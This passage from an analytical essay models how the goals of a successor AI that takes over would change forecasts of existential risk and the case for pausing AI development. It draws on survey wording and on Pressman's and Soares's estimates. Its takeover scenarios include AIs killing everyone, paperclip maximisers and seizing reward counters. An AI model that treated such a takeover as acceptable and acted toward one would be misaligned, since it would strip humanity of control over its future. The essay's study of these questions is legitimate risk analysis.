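Doubt about whether digital minds are conscious lowers the expected value of a human future too, because that future would probably also contain vast numbers of them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that digital minds are conscious, and that they are as valuable as people if they are and worthless if they aren't. A future made up entirely of digital minds then has an expected value of 0.6, compared with 1 for a future of biological people. If humans stayed in charge but gave nine tenths of their resources to digital minds, the expected value would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, only slightly better than 0.6. The human future would be clearly better only if people found out which digital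 minds were conscious and acted on the answer.

Consciousness could also make a future worse than an empty one. One of Barnett's commenters thought clever machines might have little use for pain but could well find fear and stress useful in their work. If they spent most of their lives working, even a varied and inventive civilisation might contain more misery than joy, which would make *v* negative.

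## How goal content changes a forecast of existential risk

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will take over and kill everyone. She also thinks that half of the AIs that might do this would build a civilisation as good as a human one, and that the other half would build something worthless. Her forecast of human extinction from AI should be 20%. But she should expect AI to destroy 10% of the future's potential, which is closer to what Bostrom meant by existential risk. If the good civilisations were worth only 70% as much as a human one, that expected loss would rise to 13%.

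All three answers come from nearly the same beliefs about AI, so the number depends largely on the question.

### What the surveys ask

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one question asked how likely AI was to cause human "extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of the respondents said 5% or more. Respondents had to decide whether rule by kindly machines would be severe enough to count. The question didn't ask what the machines would do with the rest of the universe. The article objects to the framing for a different reason, citing critics who think speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

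Newer figures may follow those from 2023. In July 2025, Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon.

AI Impacts has also asked researchers to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect that human-level AI might have "on humanity". Manifold's prediction market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* quotes the wording. The options range from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Someone who expected a wonderful machine civilisation to replace humanity would presumably have to choose "extremely bad".

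For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, meaning that by 2030 AI is only a capable assistant. The estimate rose to 10% if progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Given rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause at 15%.

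The two organisations' questions sort futures quite differently, and neither tracks how much value is lost.

| Future | Extinction or severe disempowerment? | More than 10% dead within five years? | Potential lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI quickly kills everyone and builds a rich civilisation | Yes | Yes | Perhaps little |
| AI quickly kills everyone and makes paperclips | Yes | Yes | Nearly all |
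| AI takes control, keeps people comfortable on Earth and turns the other stars into paperclips | Probably | No | Nearly all |
| A plague designed with AI kills a billion people, and civilisation recovers | No | Yes | Probably little |

Even specialists who answer the same question can have different futures in mind. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%. Most attendees worked on such risks, so they were likely to give high numbers. One respondent wrote that disempowerment "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another excluded any future in which people deliberately hand power to a successor that keeps many of their values, and a third excluded futures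 that people's considered preferences still strongly influence. If these respondents had counted every future in which machines are in charge, their numbers would presumably have been higher.

In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, someone who keeps a database of existential risk estimates warns that most aren't directly comparable. One covers the years before 2070 and a single kind of AI disaster, another covers the next hundred years, and a third counts only extinction caused by superintelligent AI.

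An AI takeover can be much more likely than extinction from one. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half the people alive, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Someone who accepted this and gave takeover a 20% chance would put extinction from takeover at 5%. The expected loss of potential could still be anywhere from almost nothing to 20%, depending on the AIs' goals.

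### Pressman's estimate of a worthwhile successor

Pressman dislikes the question "what is your probability of doom?" because he thinks "doom" covers at least seven outcomes. In the mildest, people survive but feel pointless beside machines that do everything better. In another, the human population shrinks because states find machine workers and soldiers cheaper than people. He compares this to what happened to American horses, whose population has fallen by about three quarters since its peak around 1920. He lists a murderous successor species and a paperclip maximiser separately, and the worst outcome on his list is torture. He says people switch between these meanings, so they seem to agree about the future more than they do.

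To estimate how likely a successor is to be worth something, he starts from Yudkowsky's description of a good future as one full of conscious beings who care about each other and have fun. He splits that description into traits and gives each a probability.

| Trait | Probability | Pressman's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The successors are conscious | 80% | They will probably build on language models, which already seem self-aware to him |
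| There is more than one of them | 90% | Developers expect to run many AIs, and interstellar distances would separate them |
| They care about each other, if they want fun | 99% | Minds that want fun have a reason to have it together |
| They get bored | 90% | Working agents need some way to break out of loops |
| They don't seize their own reward counters | 80% | Developers can't build useful agents until they have solved this problem |
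| They keep seeking out new things to learn | 90% | Successful agents already do this |

The chance that the successors have all six is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.46.

Pressman lowers this to one third because his list is incomplete. He also gave a 50% chance that successors would feel they choose freely, but left it out because he doesn't think a valuable future requires it. Someone who thinks it does would halve the product to 0.23.

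He then calculates the chance of a future in which nothing of value survives. He multiplies the chances that each trait is missing:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004.

The chance that every trait is missing at once is four in ten million, which Pressman calls negligible. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.46, or 54%. If a future's value is the product of its parts, one missing part is enough to ruin it, so 54% is the relevant figure. One of Pressman's readers pointed this out, but doubts that value is so fragile and would prefer endless identical bliss to nothing. If each trait instead supplied a sixth of the value by itself, the expected share of the value would be about 0.88.

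The figure of four in ten million is too low even for what it is meant to measure. Another reader noticed that Pressman multiplies by a 1% chance that the successors don't care about each other, but that 1% assumes they want fun. If there is only one successor and it doesn't want fun, it certainly won't care about others. Replacing the 1% with 100% raises the result a hundredfold, to four in 100,000.

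The calculation also assumes that the traits are independent, which seems unlikely on Pressman's own account. He expects AIs that rely heavily on searching through plans to be less conscious than AIs that rely mostly on language models, and he thinks strong planners are the most tempted to seize their reward counters. A single choice by developers could therefore remove several traits together. If the failures overlapped as much as his individual probabilities allow, the successors would have all six traits about 79% of the time and none of them 10% of the time. If the failures overlapped as little as possible, the successors would have all six traits only about 30% of the time, but would always have at least one.

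A third reader objected that a paperclip maximiser could have nearly everything on the list, a problem that better arithmetic can't fix. It could be conscious, run as many cooperating copies, break out of loops, make real paperclips instead of tampering with a counter, and learn all the time. Pressman treats boredom, learning and honest pursuit of goals as the ingredients of wanting fun, but an AI could have all three merely as means to some other goal. The product of his probabilities is therefore better evidence about how successors would think than about what they would want. His reduction to one third may allow for this, though he doesn't explain how he chose the figure. He advises readers to take his numbers seriously but not literally.

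### Soares's seven outcomes

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger sorted futures into seven classes by how good they are, to avoid the vagueness of "doom". They then estimated how likely each class would be under different kinds of control. The table shows Soares's rough guesses, converted to percentages, for a world in which humans somehow never build superintelligence. The last column includes the possibility that aliens, or AIs that aliens built, eventually take control of the future from us.

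| Class | Meaning | If humans keep control | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as a universe of glorious human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as a universe of lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious "meh" | Less good, but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of consciousness | 7% | 15% |
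| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no consciousness | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The columns differ so much because Soares gives humans without superintelligence only a 20% chance of keeping control. He gives a 50% chance that aliens take control and a 30% chance that misaligned AIs built by aliens do. He calls these numbers unstable and off the cuff. Converting them into a single value share would require further guesses, since "weak utopia" covers a wide range.

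Soares ranks four possible rulers of the future from best to worst: humans with a friendly superintelligence, humans without one, a randomly chosen alien species, and a misaligned AI of the kind he expects people to build. He suspects that the value of the future drops by a large factor at each step. Evolved aliens might have had to cooperate and raise young, so their values might overlap with ours. He expects developers to train AI for whatever makes it capable fastest. By default, he expects such an AI to leave a wasteland of tiny molecular shapes, so for him *v* is close to zero.

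Soares and Pressman disagree most sharply about consciousness. Soares thinks human consciousness depends on a kind of mental shortcut that we evolved by accident and that a machine wouldn't need to copy. To show that an effective agent needn't have experiences, he imagines a time machine that performs random actions and resets time whenever the world fails to fill with paperclips. The machine would produce paperclips as reliably as any brilliant planner, without thinking. He is about 90% confident that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

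This gives a randomly chosen superintelligence at most about an 11% chance of being conscious. If Pressman used 11% instead of 80%, his product would fall more than sevenfold, from 46% to about 6%. The two may not be estimating quite the same thing, because Pressman has successors of language models in mind and Soares is imagining a wider range of machines. Even so, the result depends heavily on a factor for which there is hardly any evidence.

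One reader tried to assign probabilities to Soares's classes but gave up, complaining that the exercise combined two questions, what will happen and what is good, and that it wasn't clear whose values to use. Bensinger answered that people should use their own idea of what is good. He also predicted that what he would want after knowing more and thinking longer would match what everyone else would want. If he is wrong, an average of different people's forecasts would be hard to interpret.

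### Pressman's two buttons

Pressman uses his value judgments to argue against a long pause in AI development. He asks the reader to choose between two buttons. The button for waiting starts a 30-year pause, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills 95% of people. The survivors never rebuild an industrial society because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone. The button for building has a 10% chance of creating a successor that kills everyone and then settles the universe, producing a future worth 70% of what humans would have achieved.

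Let *p* be the chance of takeover if people build, *q* the chance of permanent collapse if they wait, and *v* the worth of the successor's future, with the human future counted as 1. If a collapsed civilisation counts as 0, then

expected value of building = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *v* = 1 − *p*(1 − *v*)

expected value of waiting = 1 − *q*.

Building has the higher expected value when

*p*(1 − *v*) < *q*.

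Counting a collapse as 0 is a simplification, but it makes little difference to anybody who measures value by adding up lives. Pressman supposes that 580 million people live on Earth for another million years after the war, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ years of life. Bostrom's lower figure for a civilisation that uses the whole reachable universe well is 10³⁴ years of life.

With Pressman's numbers, building is worth 0.97 and waiting is worth 0.85. If the successor were a paperclip maximiser and *v* were 0, building would still be worth 0.90, so the successor's goals don't change which option is better in his example. He says he would rather wait if building would create a paperclip maximiser, but his figures support that choice only if the maximiser's future is much worse than an empty universe, with *v* below −0.5. He may have thought the chance of takeover by such a machine was much higher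 than 10%, or had reasons that his figures leave out.

Goals matter more when takeover is likelier. Dividing both sides of the condition by 1 − *v* gives the highest takeover risk at which building is still the better choice:

*p* < *q* ÷ (1 − *v*).

The table keeps *q* at Pressman's 15%.

| Worth of the successor's future (*v*) | Building is better if takeover risk is below |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10% |
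| 0 | 15% |
| 0.23 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 50% |

Building is better if the takeover risk is under 15%, and waiting is better if it is over 50%, whether the successor's future is worth nothing or 70% as much as ours. Between 15% and 50%, the choice depends on what the successor would want. The row for 0.23 uses Pressman's later estimate of a one-third chance that the successor is worthwhile, counting a worthwhile one as worth 0.7 and any other as worth nothing. This lowers the threshold from 50% to about 20%. The median answer at the summit was above 20%, although the attendees were estimating a broader set of outcomes.

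One reader, who believes value is fragile, thought a *v* of 0.7 was at least ten times too high. If *v* is 0.07, the threshold is about 16%, barely above the figure for paperclips.

These values of *v* compare the successor's future with the one humans would actually make, as Pressman does. If both futures are measured against the best possible one, *v* is the ratio of the two scores. For example, Greenblatt guesses that a future run by unaligned AI would achieve 3% of the best possible value, and a human one 12%. The ratio is 0.25, which again gives a threshold of 20%.

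### What the buttons leave out

The condition counts the deaths of everyone alive only for their effect on the distant future. On Pressman's numbers this doesn't change the choice, since an expected 10% of people die if we build and about 14% if we wait. But it matters whenever the takeover risk is above about 14%, which includes every case in which a valuable successor could change the decision from waiting to building. Suppose the takeover risk is 30% and the successor's future is worth 0.7. Building is then better on the original condition, with an expected loss of 0.09 against 0.15 for waiting. If the deaths of everyone alive count for 38% as much as the loss of the whole future, the expected losses are equal, and with any greater weight waiting is better.

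Many people would also object to equating the two disasters, because building a machine that kills everyone is an act, while failing to prevent a war is an omission. Pressman agrees that deliberately creating a murderous successor would be an atrocity, but he thinks accepting an unavoidable risk of one is different. Supporters of a pause dispute that the risk is unavoidable.

The 15% chance of collapse needs at least as much scrutiny as the value of the successor. It should include only collapses that are permanent and due to waiting. If civilisation eventually recovered from half of the collapses and did as well as it would have done without them, the effective risk would be 7.5%. With a 10% takeover risk, building would then be better only if *v* was above 0.25, so Pressman's discounted figure of 0.23 would narrowly favour waiting.

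Building might not prevent the war, either. Elsewhere in the same essay, Pressman expects states to fight with autonomous weapons, perhaps over Taiwan, and to automate their armies because their rivals do. Suppose that building leaves a 10% chance of the same permanent collapse. Building is then worth

0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × (1 − *v*)),

which is 0.87 for a successor worth 0.7, 0.83 for one worth 0.23, and 0.81 for a paperclip maximiser. Waiting is still worth 0.85. So a fairly small change to the war risk makes the successor's goals decisive in the very example where they seemed not to matter.

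Pressman also assumes that if neither disaster happens, both buttons lead to an equally good human future. One of his readers doubted this because a handful of AI companies would decide whose values an obedient superintelligence served, and the reader trusted none of their leaders. If building without a takeover leads to a future worth only 0.8 under a few powerful humans, then building is worth 0.79, less than waiting, even if the successor after a takeover is worth 0.7. Pressman worries instead about waiting, because he thinks present-day values are unusually benevolent and egalitarian, and that whoever builds superintelligence after a long pause or a war may have worse ones.

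The buttons understate the risk of waiting by assigning it no chance of takeover. This assumes that people would either solve the problem by the end of the pause or never build the machine. If a pause didn't change how safely people built AI, it would only add the risk of war to the risk of takeover. The case for delay therefore depends on how much delay would reduce *p*.

### Delay and safety work

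Let *p*′ be the takeover risk after a delay. Delaying and then building is better than building now when

(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*′(1 − *v*)) > 1 − *p*(1 − *v*).

If Pressman's 15% risk of collapse is spread evenly over the 30 years, it comes to about 0.54% a year, or about 2.7% over a five-year delay. The table shows how much the delay would have to reduce the takeover risk to be worthwhile.

| Worth of the successor's future (*v*) | If takeover risk now is 10%, it must fall below | If takeover risk now is 30%, it must fall below |
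|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 28.1% |
| 0.23 | 6.7% | 27.2% |
| 0.7 | 1.1% | 21.7% |

Someone who expects paperclips should accept the delay if it removes a quarter of a 10% risk, but someone who expects a successor worth 0.7 should accept it only if it removes almost nine tenths, because they think takeover would destroy much less value. When the starting risk is 30%, both should accept a delay that cuts it to 20%. A forecaster who believes the rich-goals view has a reason to require a larger reduction in risk from a pause, but may still support one.

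Soares wants people to hold off building superintelligence until they know how to align it, but he thinks never building it would lead to a future orders of magnitude worse than one with a friendly superintelligence. He can consistently support a long delay and oppose a permanent ban because he puts *v* near zero and thinks aligned AI could do an enormous amount of good.

Safety work can reduce the expected loss, *p*(1 − *v*), by making takeover less likely or by giving the AIs that might take over better goals. Lowering the takeover risk by one percentage point saves 1% of the future's value if the successor would make paperclips (*v* = 0), but only 0.3% if *v* is 0.7. So a high *v* makes preventing takeover less urgent by this standard, though not for people who care mainly about those now alive or about the human species.

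Let *p* be the probability of an AI takeover and *v* the fraction of the future's value that would survive one. Raising *v* by 0.1 reduces the expected loss by a tenth of *p*. If the takeover risk is 10%, this saves 1% of the future's value, as much as lowering the risk of takeover by a paperclip maximizer, which would preserve none of that value, from 10% to 9%. If the takeover risk is 50%, it saves 5%. The less confident people are that they can keep control, the more reason they have to care about what an uncontrolled AI would want. But trying to give better goals to an AI that might take over could be dangerous if it persuades developers that losing control would be acceptable and they take less care to avoid it.

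Research into what goals training gives AIs could also help people decide whether to build at all. Suppose the takeover risk is 30%, Pressman's two buttons are the only options, and the successor's future has a one-third chance of being worth 0.7 and a two-thirds chance of being worth nothing. Without knowing which, people would do better to wait, with an expected loss of 15%. If they could find out first, they would build in the good case, with an expected loss of 9%, and wait in the bad one. Their average loss would fall to 13%, so the knowledge would be worth 2% of the entire future. At a takeover risk of 10%, they would build in either case, so the knowledge would be worth nothing for this decision.
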